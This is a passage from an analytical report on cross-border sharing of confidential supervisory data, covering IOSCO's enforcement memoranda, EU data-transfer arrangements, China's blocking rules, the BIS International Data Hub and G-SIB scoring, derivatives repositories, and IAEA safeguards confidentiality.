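They are much weaker evidence that the requests succeed. IOSCO's 2022 release describes the same total once as requests and once as exchanges, so it is unclear whether a refused request counts. Even if refusals are excluded, a complete file that arrives within a week and a partial one that arrives after a year would presumably each count once. The total also doesn't show how many cases ended in a penalty. The 2024 average is 49 exchanges per signatory, but regulators of large markets probably account for far more than that and many small ones for almost none. As with reports of side effects, there is no denominator, because nobody knows how many cross-border frauds there were to investigate.

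### The enhanced memorandum

Insider dealers now leave traces in phone and internet records, which the 2002 text does not list. IOSCO's *Enhanced Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* (2016) adds the power to obtain these records, along with other powers. It has two classes of signatory, A.1 and A.2, which differ in their access to communications.

| Help available | 2002 memorandum | Enhanced, A.2 | Enhanced, A.1 |
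|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, brokerage and ownership records | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Witness statements | At least voluntary ones | Power to compel attendance | Power to compel attendance |
| Auditors' working papers | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Freezing of assets | Not listed | Where the law permits; otherwise help with the procedure | Same as A.2 |
| Subscriber records from phone and internet companies; recordings held by regulated firms | Not listed | Not required | Yes |

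The subscriber records show who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. An investigator can get the conversation itself only if a regulated firm, such as a broker, recorded it.

The enhanced version also tackles delay. A regulator must acknowledge a request within seven working days and answer a query about its progress within another seven, but it has no deadline for sending the file. The new text is, if anything, looser than the old one on refusals, because it drops the word "essential" and lets a regulator decline on grounds of "public or national interest".

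IOSCO began taking applications for the new memorandum in 2017 and wants all signatories of the 2002 one to move to it eventually, but they have been slow to do so. SFC's *IOSCO EMMOU*, a list kept by Hong Kong's securities regulator, showed 29 signatories on 11 December 2025, 20 in class A.1 and nine in A.2. A May 2025 statement, Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Signs IOSCO's Enhanced Multilateral MOU for Greater Cross-Border Assistance*, implies 30. The United States, India, Brazil and Singapore are in A.1, and the United Kingdom, Australia, Switzerland and South Korea are in A.2. Mainland China, Japan, France and Germany are in neither class.

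IOSCO set up a working group to find out why members were applying to join the newer version more slowly than expected, and says applications have risen as a result. One obvious possible reason is access to phone records, which privacy law often reserves for the police. That might explain why the British and Australian regulators are in A.2, but it cannot fully explain why others have not joined at all, because A.2 doesn't require phone records. Members may also feel little pressure to join, since signing either version meets IOSCO's requirement and two regulators can go on cooperating under the 2002 text for as long as either wants to.

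### Reconciling exchange with EU data protection law

A broker's client records contain a lot of personal data, and EU law restricts sending such data out of the European Economic Area (EEA). If the European Commission has not recognised the destination country's data protection as adequate, the sender generally needs safeguards that include enforceable rights for the people concerned, which a non-binding memorandum may not provide.

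The securities regulators responded with a supplementary "administrative arrangement", which is also non-binding. The European Data Protection Board, the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, accepted it in *Opinion 4/2019 on the draft Administrative Arrangement* (2019). Under the arrangement, a regulator sends only the personal data that the purpose requires, and the recipient deletes the data when it no longer needs them. People can ask whether a regulator has sent their data abroad, see the data and have errors corrected, although a regulator may restrict these rights to protect an investigation. If a regulator breaks the terms, they can seek redress before a court or another competent body.

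The rules on onward sharing are stricter than in the memorandum. A recipient generally needs the sender's written consent to send the data to an outside party in another country, along with assurances from that party. It can still pass data to a prosecutor or court in its own country for a purpose consistent with the original request. It must warn the sender before it obeys a court order.

The arrangement is not binding, so the board relied on two things outside its text to meet the law's requirement for enforceable rights. First, national law provides the redress, and the arrangement mostly directs people to it. Second, the European regulator stops sending data if a recipient ignores the terms. The board made its approval conditional on full compliance and told data protection authorities to suspend transfers if the safeguards failed. A month later EDPS (2019), the supervisor for the EU's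 own institutions, authorised the EU's markets authority to use the arrangement as well.

At the end of 2024 the arrangement had 63 signatories, 30 in the EEA and 33 outside it. Many of the memorandum's signatories outside the EEA have not signed the arrangement, though some do not need to because the Commission has already recognised their country's law. The EU's AI Act also requires a confidentiality arrangement for sharing with foreign regulators.

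### Blocking statutes and the case of China

Some countries have blocking statutes, which forbid companies to hand certain records to foreign authorities. China is the main example in this field. Its securities regulator signed the IOSCO memorandum in 2007, but five years later the US Securities and Exchange Commission was still struggling to get audit papers on Chinese companies listed in New York. The commission brought proceedings against the Chinese affiliates of five accounting networks, which replied that Chinese law did not allow them to send the papers directly. Four of the affiliates settled in 2015 for $500,000 each. By then the Chinese regulator had begun to pass papers to the commission.

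China has since written the restriction into Article 177 of its Securities Law, in force since March 2020. Foreign regulators may not gather evidence directly on Chinese territory. Organisations and individuals need the consent of the Chinese securities regulator and the other government departments concerned before sending documents about securities business out of the country.

On paper this need not conflict with the IOSCO memorandum, because the Chinese regulator can still answer a request, but it blocks every other way of getting evidence from China. The memorandum leaves A free to seek evidence in other ways, such as ordering a company listed on its own exchange to produce documents. If those documents are in China, however, the company would break Chinese law by obeying. A then has to go through the Chinese regulator, which can invoke the national interest and may need other departments'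 agreement before it sends anything. IOSCO's screening can establish that a regulator has the power to consent, but not how often it will do so.

China's regulator does still sign cooperation agreements. It signed one with Oman's regulator on 2 November 2026 and now has them with regulators in 68 countries and regions, according to National Business Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper. The number of agreements doesn't show how many files China sends. Its absence from the enhanced memorandum may be better evidence of how far it cooperates, since every signatory must be able to share audit papers.

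### Routine supervision and the fund statistics

The memorandum is for enforcement. A regulator that suspects no offence and only wants to know how a foreign investment adviser is managing its risks needs a separate agreement. The US and French regulators signed one in October 2026, Newsfile (2026) reported. A group of Asia-Pacific regulators has had a multilateral one since at least 2022, according to Securities Commission Malaysia's *International Profiling*. In an October 2025 review of crypto regulation, IOSCO recommended looking at ways to cooperate beyond enforcement. It found that regulators made relatively little use of the existing channels for cross-border sharing, even though most large crypto firms operate worldwide.

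IOSCO's investment fund statistics work in almost the opposite way. National regulators send figures on the funds in their markets without needing to suspect anyone of wrongdoing, and IOSCO publishes only totals, so readers can't identify individual funds. The fourth edition came out in March 2026, with a release carried by Mondo Visione. It reported that the combined net assets of the major types of fund grew in 2024, that hedge funds borrowed more than ordinary open-ended and closed-ended funds, and that investment was concentrated in a small number of countries.

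If funds in twenty countries increased their borrowing at once, the regulators could see the rise in the totals. To find out which funds were behind it, they would have to go back to asking one another.

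## The shared data on the largest banks held in Basel

In 2008, bank supervisors each knew a great deal about their own banks, but none could add up how much banks in several countries could lose if one firm failed. Some supervisors now pool data on about thirty large banks at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution in Basel, Switzerland, owned by central banks.

### A loss that no single supervisor could see

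Suppose banks A, B and C, in three countries, hold similar bonds and have all bought default protection from the same insurer. The insurer has 3 billion of capital to pay claims. Then the bonds lose 30% of their value.

| Bank, each with its own supervisor | Protection bought (billions) | Claim on the insurer (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1.2 |
| B | 5 | 1.5 |
| C | 6 | 1.8 |
| Total | 15 | 4.5 |

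C's supervisor sees a claim of 1.8 billion on an insurer with 3 billion and concludes that the insurer can pay. The supervisors of A and B have even less reason to worry. But the claims add up to 4.5 billion, so the insurer pays only two-thirds of what it owes.

The supervisors would also overestimate how far the bonds could fall before the insurer could no longer pay. A 20% loss on the full 15 billion would use up its 3 billion of capital. Going by C's figures alone, it could pay until the bonds lost half their value, and going by A's, until they lost three-quarters.

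The insurer could have worked out the total, and its own regulator could have asked for it. But that would have helped the bank supervisors only if somebody told them, and a firm in that position has little reason to disclose it.

### The trade behind the first table

In *Remarks at the BIS International Data Hub 10th Anniversary Conference*, Michael Hsu (2023) describes a similar case. He was then acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank supervisor, and had worked at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before the crisis.

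In the mid-2000s many large banks bought top-rated bonds backed by pools of loans. In Hsu's example, a bond yielded 0.25% and the bank paid 0.15% for a credit default swap. Under this contract, the seller covers the loss if the bond defaults. The bank kept the remaining 0.10%, or $1 million a year on $1 billion of bonds, apparently without risk.

Most reports to senior managers left out the trade because its net market risk was zero. The bank would lose money only if the bond and the seller of the swap failed together, and most models gave that a very low probability. But the main sellers were a few specialist insurers, including Ambac, FGIC and MBIA. In a slump that hit the bonds, many banks would claim on these insurers at once, so the two failures were closely linked.

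Examiners at the SEC and analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York noticed the trade at about the same time, and one of the analysts called Hsu to compare notes. Together they drew up a table with a row for each bank and a column for each insurer. In each cell they put the total face value of the protection the bank had bought from that insurer. Hsu calls the sums "eye-opening" but does not give them. Face value overstates what a bank is likely to lose, as the invented table shows, but calculating it doesn't require a model, and the models had gone wrong.

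In 2008 the Senior Supervisors Group, a forum for supervisors of large international banks, was trying to find out which banks were exposed to firms like Lehman Brothers and the insurer AIG. It adopted the layout and extended it to banks outside the United States. Later versions added loans, secured borrowing, and payment and settlement activities. When investors began to fear a Greek default in 2011, and then trouble in Portugal, Ireland, Italy and Spain, supervisors used the report to see how exposed banks were to those countries and to one another.

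### How the International Data Hub works

The G20, a group of large economies, had meanwhile asked the Financial Stability Board (FSB) for a permanent arrangement. The FSB coordinates the work of financial authorities across countries. FSB (2013) announced that data collection had begun in March 2013 at the new International Data Hub, which BIS hosts. Supervisors transferred the crisis report to the hub.

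A bank fills in a common template and sends it to the authority in its home country. Analysts there compile the figures and pass them to the hub. The hub's staff clean the figures, combine them with those from other countries and write reports. Some of the data arrive monthly and some quarterly.

The FSB planned the template in three phases:

- **Credit, from March 2013:** how much each bank stands to lose on each of its main counterparties, along with its total exposures.
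- **Funding:** which institutions each bank depends on for its own borrowing.
- **Balance sheet:** the bank's assets and liabilities as a whole.

In 2013 the FSB described the second and third phases only as possible extensions, but the hub now holds all three kinds of data. If one large lender stopped lending to banks, the funding figures would show which banks had relied on it. The insurer table could not show this, and the credit figures would show nothing unusual. The FSB also expected the second phase to show how concentrated banks' business was in particular sectors and markets.

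A common template is of little use if banks name the same counterparty differently. If Bank A recorded the insurer's parent company and Bank B recorded a subsidiary, the column would split in two and each half would look harmless. Drug agencies solved a similar problem with shared dictionaries. Financial authorities have introduced the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-digit code for each company that takes part in financial transactions, and banks can use it when they report to the BIS. But according to *Guidance Note 3* (2023) from the IFC, a committee of central bank statisticians, several central banks still used their own codes for financial firms, and work on linking companies to their parents was continuing.

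The participating authorities share data under a single multilateral framework. The Hub Governance Group, made up of senior officials from the member supervisors, oversees what the hub collects and who receives the results. A technical group looks after data quality. The BIS provides staff and computers, but the supervisors keep control of the data.

| Recipients | What they receive | Condition |
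|---|---|---|
| Designated staff at the banks' home supervisors | Confidential reports on links between the banks and on their main counterparties | Participation in the hub |
| Designated staff at selected international institutions | Special reports with aggregate figures | Approval by every participating authority |
| Everyone else | Nothing | – |

The approval rule, which BIS sets out in its description of the hub, is a strict form of originator consent. One authority can stop a report to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) even if its own banks account for a tiny part of the totals. Despite this veto, access has widened. In 2013 the FSB said that the hub would share reports only with the participating supervisors. Ten years later Hsu said that the IMF, the FSB and BIS itself received aggregated monitoring reports. Authorities were presumably readier to agree once they had seen the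 hub keep their data safe. This is a useful precedent for an assessment body, because the IMF and the FSB receive findings drawn from confidential data even though they do not supervise the banks either.

A country's supervisor has no claim to the reports if none of the thirty banks has its headquarters there, even if the country's companies borrow heavily from those banks. It would have to rely on what the banks' home supervisors chose to tell it.

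### Who reports, and whether China does

In October 2023, 25 global and five domestic systemically important banks from 11 jurisdictions reported to at least one of the hub's datasets, according to Hsu. A systemically important bank is one whose failure could damage the financial system, either worldwide or mainly at home. BIS gives no newer count. Finadium's *Basel Committee details additional indicators in G-SIB assessment* reported that the global list had 29 banks in 2025.

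Hsu said the 25 global banks made up more than 80% of the list, so at most six were missing. China has five banks on the list, according to GARP's *China's Largest Banks Increase in Systemic Importance* (2025), so all five could be among the missing. Hsu thanks reporting teams in Asia, but Japanese banks alone would account for that. Neither Hsu nor BIS names the 11 jurisdictions, so China's absence is only a plausible guess.

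Whichever bank is missing, a partial pool can be worse than none if its members forget that it is partial, and the harm can spread beyond that bank. Suppose that C's supervisor had stayed out while the supervisors of A and B pooled their figures. They would have found 9 billion of protection and, with the bonds down 30%, claims of 2.7 billion. Because the insurer has 3 billion, they would have concluded, without C's figures, that it could pay everyone.

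Supervisors can see part of the position of a bank outside the hub, because the reporting banks declare what it owes them. They cannot declare what it has lent to others. If a large Chinese bank stayed out, supervisors could see which of their own banks would lose money if it failed, but they could not see which borrowers' failure would bring it down.

### What the banks asked for

Two associations of financial firms, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA) and the Institute of International Finance, commented on the FSB's proposed template. They asked for an observation period before the template took full effect, and for clear rules, set after consultation, on who could use the data and how the authorities would protect it. They also wanted principles to govern such collections and an industry advisory group. According to GFMA's summary of their letter, they also suggested a permanent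 board of supervisors to oversee international data requests, which might have kept several bodies from asking a bank for much the same figures in different formats.

The FSB met some of these wishes. It introduced the template in phases, used existing BIS definitions for the aggregate exposures, and invited private firms to a workshop in Basel in May 2012. It left national authorities to maintain the template and help banks fill it in. To protect confidentiality, it let only participating supervisors see the reports and put a governance group in charge. But that group consists of the authorities themselves, and the 2013 announcement mentions neither an industry advisory group nor a permanent reporting board.

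Keeping banks out of the governance group seems right, since a bank should not help decide which of its rivals' figures a supervisor may see. The complaint about duplicate requests is stronger, and authorities can address it without collecting less data. The IFC describes how companies in Portugal, for example, send accounting, tax and statistical figures to four public bodies in one electronic submission.

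### Averages from the Basel Committee's sample

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which the BIS also hosts, sets international standards for how much capital and cash banks should hold. To see what effects these standards have, the committee collects figures twice a year, through national supervisors, from a much larger group of banks than the hub covers.

The March 2026 edition used data from 150 banks. Basel Committee (2026) counted 101 of them as large international banks, including 29 on the global list. It describes the submissions as voluntary and confidential, though some countries make them compulsory. In the EU, the EBA's *Decision amending Decision on the monitoring of Basel supervisory standards* (2026) requires participating banks to complete some parts of the templates but only to do their best with others, such as the one on crypto assets.

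The published results name no bank and break most averages down by three large regions rather than by country. Under the final version of the current standards, known as Basel III, the minimum core capital of the large international banks would rise by 1.0% in Europe and 3.9% in the rest of the world. It would fall by 1.7% in the Americas, a figure based on only 13 banks.

Even totals can cover very few firms. The Committee reports that three banks had a combined liquidity shortfall of €18.3 billion at the end of 2024. It doesn't name them, but each of the three could subtract its own shortfall to find the combined shortfall of the other two.

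A change in the sample can also look like a change in the banks. In September 2026 the Committee reported on data from the end of 2025. *Basileia III* (Alves, 2026), a Portuguese news report on the results, gives the average effect of the final standards on large international banks' minimum capital as 2.2%, up from 1.7% six months earlier. The Committee attributed the rise mainly to a larger sample. These banks' total assets rose 17% in the same half-year, from €58.9 trillion to €69.2 trillion, and most of that increase must also come from banks joining the sample.

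To get around this, the Committee calculates some results from a "balanced" data set, which includes only banks that reported at every date. In June 2025 the average ratio of the highest-quality capital to risk-weighted assets was 13.9% for all the large international banks that reported and 14.1% for the balanced set. The balanced set is better for following a trend, but it leaves out banks that joined late and banks that dropped out, which may have done so because they were in difficulty.

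The Committee also notes that turmoil at some banks outside the sample barely affected the liquidity of sampled banks. Supervisors choose the sample to be representative, but coverage is much thinner among smaller banks, where a crisis can start.

### Thirteen figures that banks publish by name

The largest banks must publish some of their figures under their own names. The rule applies to banks with total exposures above €200 billion, and to banks that were on the global list the year before. They have four months from the end of their financial year to publish 13 indicators. The Basel Committee's *Macroprudential supervisory measures* groups them as follows:

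| Category | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures |
| Cross-border activity | Claims; liabilities |
| Links with other financial firms | Assets; liabilities; securities issued |
| How hard the bank would be to replace | Assets held for clients; payments; underwriting; trading volume, in two parts |
| Complexity | Derivatives outside exchanges; hard-to-value assets; securities held for trading or sale |

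The public indicators differ from the hub's data mostly in being less detailed. One indicator gives a bank's total lending to all other financial firms, whereas the hub's figures show its exposure to each major one, so nobody could build the insurer table from the public indicators.

Banks also submit items that they need not publish. According to the Basel Committee's *Instructions for the end-2025 G-SIB assessment exercise* (2026), banks send their workbooks to their own supervisors, never directly to the Committee. The supervisors forward the raw data to the Committee's secretariat, which treats them as confidential and shares them, including the banks' names, with a small working group. The 13 indicators may circulate more widely because they are public.

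The workbook has some simple safeguards against bad data. A bank may enter zero only if it has no business of that kind, and it must mark the cell as a confirmed zero so that analysts can tell it from a missing answer. If a bank supplies nothing, its supervisor has to estimate the values from public information. A bank gains little by refusing, because the estimate might make it look worse than its real figures would.

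The indicators determine how much extra capital a bank on the global list must hold. For each indicator, the Committee calculates the bank's share of the total for the whole sample of about 75 banks, in basis points (hundredths of a percent). A bank that handles 3% of the sample's payments scores 300 on payments. The overall score is the average of the five category scores, with the score for how hard a bank would be to replace capped at 500.

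Suppose a bank scores 700 in the category capped at 500 and 150 in each of the other four. Its overall score is (500 + 4 × 150) / 5, or 220. Under the Basel Committee's published thresholds, a bank that scores from 130 to 229 must hold extra capital equal to 1.0% of its risk-weighted assets. Without the cap, the bank would score 260 and have to hold 1.5%.

No supervisor could calculate this score from its own banks' data alone, because the calculation needs the total for the whole sample. The score also affects how much extra capital a bank must hold. Finadium reported that in 2025 this requirement rose from 1.5% to 2.0% for Bank of America and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, and fell to 1.0% for Deutsche Bank.

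Because so much depends on the score, banks have a reason to improve it artificially. Most of the figures are for the end of the financial year, so a bank close to a threshold could cut back its trading in December and build it up again in January. Supervisors call this window dressing. In October 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments to counter it and opened a consultation on the whole method. Collecting data more often makes window dressing harder, and the hub already collects some of its data monthly.

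The consultation may also reduce the reporting burden on banks. Walker (2026), in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*, wrote that raising the threshold from €200 billion to €350 billion would cut the additional reporting pool by 60%. The 24 banks that would be exempted are the smaller ones above the present threshold, so the totals would probably shrink by a smaller share than the number of banks. But outsiders would lose a regular source of information on each of them.

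### Derivatives records that nobody could add up

Supervisors tried to go further with derivatives, but the effort stalled. After the crisis, regulators in many countries required firms to report derivatives traded outside exchanges to trade repositories, which are databases that record each contract. The repositories were in different countries, and no authority could use them to see the worldwide market.

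Adding up the repositories' totals can count the same trade twice. If a bank in London makes a trade worth 10 million with a bank in New York, each may report it to a repository in its own country, and the sum will show 20 million. Removing the duplicate requires matching the two records, which in turn requires a code that both banks attach to the trade. Gross totals also don't show which positions offset each other. A firm that has bought protection from one bank and sold the same amount to another may face little net risk, but anyone who sees only its gross total would think it heavily exposed.

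An FSB study group therefore compared three ways to combine the records themselves. In February 2014 the FSB (2014) put out a draft for comment, and the FSB (2014) published the final study that September:

- **Physical centralisation:** one body copies the records into a single database.
- **Logical centralisation:** the records stay in the repositories, but a central system lets authorities search and combine them as if they were in one place.
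- **Collection by each authority:** every authority gathers the raw records it needs and adds them up itself.

According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Feasibility study on approaches to aggregate OTC derivatives data*, the study found either form of centralisation strongly preferable to leaving the work to each authority. This is unsurprising, because every authority would otherwise have to negotiate access to every repository and repeat the same matching.

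Some laws prevented firms from reporting complete records to a repository, for instance by restricting the disclosure of a client's name, while others kept authorities from seeing records in repositories abroad. Markets Media's *Legal barriers hinder trade reporting data* describes removing these legal barriers as a step towards "any future FSB decision" on a global mechanism, so the FSB had not yet decided to build one.

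Even if the law had allowed all the data to be shared, the records would have been hard to match. Markets Media reported that the FSB also found problems in combining data from several repositories within a single country, which foreign secrecy laws could not explain. In March 2023, more than eight years after the study, the IFC still described common codes for trades and products as work in progress.

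The hub avoided most of these difficulties by limiting its scope. It asked roughly thirty banks for figures on their main counterparties, through home supervisors that already had authority over the banks, and promised to share the results only with those supervisors. A global derivatives database would have needed records from thousands of firms and access for many more authorities.

Non-bank finance poses a similar problem. In 2023, Hsu gave the example of a popular trade in which hedge funds buy US government bonds with borrowed money and sell futures on them. Better data had let authorities see who was taking part, but Hsu warned that they were still some way from full visibility. The hub can add up what its banks have lent to one large fund but not what the fund has borrowed elsewhere.

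At a 2026 meeting, the Basel Committee discussed private credit, meaning lending by funds instead of banks. Banks' direct exposures looked limited in total, but the Committee wanted to monitor their indirect exposures closely. It endorsed more cross-border data sharing and welcomed the FSB's efforts to improve data collection, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee to Release Report on Technology Risk Management*. These statements of intent don't specify who would hold the data or under which law. In a programme that ran from 2016 to 2021, the G20 had already encouraged its members, without obliging them, to share more detailed data and to revisit confidentiality rules if necessary.

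### Whether the hub has changed a decision

The best evidence that the reports were useful comes from the euro crisis. Hsu says the supervisors' report was "highly valuable" at the time and the only way for authorities to see banks' exposures to governments and to one another as a whole. But Hsu doesn't name a decision that anyone made because of it. The crisis also began two years before the hub opened, and Hsu was speaking at an anniversary conference, where a speaker would be unlikely to criticize the reports.

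The earlier table of bond insurers shows that regulators can see a risk and still not contain it. The sums startled the people who made the table, but the insurers still got into trouble, and Hsu does not say what the SEC or the New York Fed did next. A supervisor that sees a dangerous total still has to persuade several banks to give up a profitable trade, some of them perhaps in countries where it has no authority.

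Credit Suisse would be an obvious test of the shared data. The bank was on the global list when it collapsed in March 2023 and UBS took it over. Hsu did not mention it when speaking half a year later, but that is weak evidence, since the hub's rules would have kept Hsu from describing what the reports contained. Depositors also lost confidence in Credit Suisse, and a table of exposures could have shown who would suffer from its failure without predicting when the run would start.

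Some indirect evidence suggests that supervisors value the hub. They extended it from credit to funding and whole balance sheets, and they agreed to let international institutions see some of the results. This evidence is weaker than the securities regulators' voluntary requests, because the hub's reports arrive on schedule whether or not anyone uses them. The reports may also fail to reach the people who need them. IFC notes that supervisory data often stay in separate systems even within a central bank that supervises banks itself, and limiting the hub's reports to designated staff could make this worse.

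Hsu suggests that the main benefit comes more from asking and answering questions together than from the reports. This is plausible, because analysts who compare figures every month know whom to call in a crisis, and a telephone call led to the first table. But if contact matters most, regular meetings might provide much of it without a central store of confidential data.

The supervisors could settle part of this by publishing an old report, such as one from 2011, with a note on what each authority did after reading it. Most of the loans and swaps that banks held that year have since expired, so publishing this would probably reveal little that could still hurt a bank.

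## How the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps safeguards information secret

Unlike the data hub in Basel, which relies on national supervisors to supply figures and check the banks' books, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna sends its own inspectors to check what national authorities declare. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any, and they accept *safeguards* to show that they are keeping that promise. Each state declares its nuclear material, and the IAEA verifies that nobody diverts it to weapons. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states and maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also verified more than 24,000 seals, which show whether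 someone has opened a container or a door.

A leaked inspection file could do more damage than a leaked bank report. A competitor or a government that wants nuclear weapons could learn from it how a plant enriches uranium, and an air force could learn where the material is. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear plants in June 2025, and Iran has since accused the IAEA's head of passing information to its enemies.

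### From the plant operator to Vienna

A plant operator normally reports to its own national authority. The standard safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153 (1972), requires each state to run a system that accounts for all its nuclear material. The IAEA then checks that system's findings by making its own measurements and observations.

In the United States, the national authority is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Under its rule *§ 75.13 Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, the NRC must send the IAEA everything operators submit for safeguards, with a few exceptions. The European Union has a similar duty to send drug reports to Uppsala.

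The main exception lets an operator ask the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) not to send a document to the IAEA in Vienna, provided the information is especially sensitive and the operator customarily keeps it confidential. The operator must ask when it submits the document, mark the passages concerned and explain its reasons in full. The NRC then weighs the operator's competitive position against the United States' promise to cooperate with the IAEA, and takes into account that the IAEA must protect commercial secrets. If the NRC agrees, it chooses a place where the IAEA can examine the document.

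When an operator asks the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to keep a document from the public, the request doesn't apply to the IAEA. The NRC can therefore refuse to show a drawing to a newspaper and still send it to the IAEA. Sharing the drawing with inspectors who are bound to secrecy is much less risky for the operator than publishing it where rivals could see it.

The NRC can also withhold certain information from the IAEA entirely, where the safeguards agreements allow it. This is probably because the United States is one of five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which accept safeguards voluntarily and only at selected facilities. The standard agreement for other states lets them keep a sensitive design in their own country, but they must let the IAEA see it there.

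Most states now send their declarations through a secure web portal, which 127 states had joined by the end of June 2025 (IAEA, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards*, 2025).

### Four layers of rules

The IAEA's oldest secrecy rules are in its founding Statute, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints in its briefing book on the treaty. Article VII.F forbids staff, including guards, to disclose "any industrial secret or other confidential information" that they learn through their work. Staff may not take instructions from anyone outside the IAEA, and member states promise not to try to influence them.

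The standard safeguards agreement, which dates from 1972, binds the IAEA as an institution, whereas the Statute binds only people. *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) contains its text. Under paragraph 5, the IAEA may not publish what it learns or pass it to any state, organisation or person. It may give specific information to its own staff and to the Board of Governors, the 35 states that oversee it, but only as far as its safeguards work requires. The Board may publish summarised information on a state's nuclear material only if the state agrees, which is a form of originator consent. Older agreements, based on a text from the 1960s, let the Board publish summary lists of safeguarded items without the state's consent and required consent only for further information.

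Paragraph 8 limits what the IAEA collects in the first place. It may require only the minimum information it needs to do its job.

The Additional Protocol, a model text from 1997 that states can add to their agreements, greatly increased that minimum. A state that accepts it must describe every building on a nuclear site and supply a map. The state must also declare research that relates to nuclear fuel but involves no nuclear material, its exports of certain equipment, and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. By mid-2025, 144 states had a protocol in force.

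In exchange, Article 15 of the protocol requires the IAEA to maintain a "stringent regime" against disclosure. The regime must cover the handling of confidential information, staff employment conditions, and the procedure for actual or alleged breaches.

The Board's confidentiality regime sets the rules for protecting safeguards information. Iran recounts the regime's history in a complaint that the IAEA circulated as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). The committee that drafted the protocol assumed that the Board would adopt a confidentiality regime before the protocol or at the same time. The Board endorsed the main rules in March 1997 and asked for a supplement, which a group of experts discussed that November. States therefore knew how the IAEA would protect the new information before they had to provide it. Under these rules, a state can ask the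 IAEA to classify a document as safeguards confidential, and the IAEA cannot declassify it without the state's consent.

### Drawings that stay at home

Under paragraph 8 of the standard agreement, a state can ask the IAEA to examine an especially sensitive design on the state's own premises. Suppose a country builds an enrichment plant with a new type of centrifuge. Inspectors need to know how the pipes run to decide where to put cameras and take measurements. They could study the drawings in a government office in the capital and come back a year later to compare them with the modified plant. The drawings would never go to IAEA headquarters in Vienna, so nobody could steal them from there.

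The state has to keep the drawings available for further examination, but the IAEA depends on the state for access. If relations break down, the IAEA can lose access to every design it has not copied. In February 2026 it was trying to examine the design of a new Iranian enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). It offered to do this at the plant or at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran. By June the IAEA had not visited the plant and did not know its exact location.

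Under *managed access*, set out in Article 7 of the Additional Protocol, a state can ask for limits on what inspectors see during a visit in order to protect commercial secrets, meet safety or security requirements, or avoid spreading knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. For example, an operator might cover a control panel but let the inspectors walk around the room and take samples. The limits must still let inspectors answer the question they came to answer, so an operator can't cover a whole hall if they are there to find out whether it contains centrifuges.

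States also have some control over who inspects them. The IAEA needs a state's consent to assign it an inspector, and has to propose someone else if the state objects. A government can use this to keep out a national of a hostile country. If it refuses so many people that inspections suffer, the Director General can take the matter to the Board. The Statute also lets the state's officials accompany inspectors, as long as this doesn't delay the inspectors.

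### Access inside the IAEA

The safeguards department runs its own information security. Staff classify information by sensitivity and can open only what they need for their work. Information in the higher classes is kept on a network with no internet connection. The department trains staff in security and tests its defences regularly. In the year to June 2025, it finished improving intruder detection on its internet-connected network because both criminal and targeted attacks had increased. The IAEA does not say how many attacks were attempted or whether any succeeded.

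Staff remain bound by confidentiality rules after they leave the agency. The staff regulations, which Iran's complaint quotes, forbid them to pass on unpublished information, use it for private gain or publish anything based on it without the Director General's written approval. When they leave, they must confirm that they have no confidential safeguards documents and promise not to reveal what they know.

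This promise is hard to enforce. The IAEA can dismiss an employee who talks to a journalist, but it has much less power over someone who has retired. Departing inspectors will also remember details such as a plant's layout, even after the IAEA has checked that they returned their laptops.

### What the Board and the public receive

The Board receives detailed reports on states that cause concern. It also receives the annual Safeguards Implementation Report, which gives the IAEA's conclusions along with the number and type of facilities, the inspection effort and the cost. The report is restricted, but each year the Board authorises the release of a short Safeguards Statement and some background. The Statement groups states by what the IAEA was able to conclude about them.

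The latest full breakdown is for 2024, when the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states.

| States | Conclusion for 2024 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | Declared material remained in peaceful activities | 61 |
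| Comprehensive agreement only | Declared material remained in peaceful activities | 31 |
| India, Israel and Pakistan | The particular items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities | 3 |
| Five nuclear-weapon states | Material at selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or the state withdrew it as its agreement allows | 5 |
| States with an outdated small quantities protocol | None | 15 |

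To conclude that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use (the "broader conclusion"), the IAEA has to look for hidden material and activities as well as check what the state has declared. The 15 states without a conclusion lack one because the IAEA has too little information, not because they are under particular suspicion. They have little or no nuclear material, and an old protocol excuses them from an initial report and from inspections.

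The EU (2026) told the Board that 75 states again received the broader conclusion for 2025 and that evaluations of another 63 were continuing. The IAEA could not draw a conclusion about material at several Iranian plants. It could not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from verifying some of the material.

Such broad classes can make a state look more reassuring than it is. Iran has a comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol in force, and far too much nuclear material for a small quantities protocol, so it must have been one of the 31 states whose declared material remained in peaceful activities in 2024. But on 31 May 2025 the Director General sent the Board a report on the possible presence of undeclared material in Iran, and on 12 June the Board found the country in breach of its safeguards agreement. Both findings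 can be true because the class covers only what Iran had declared, so the table alone would not have warned a reader of the breach.

### Trusting a conclusion without its evidence

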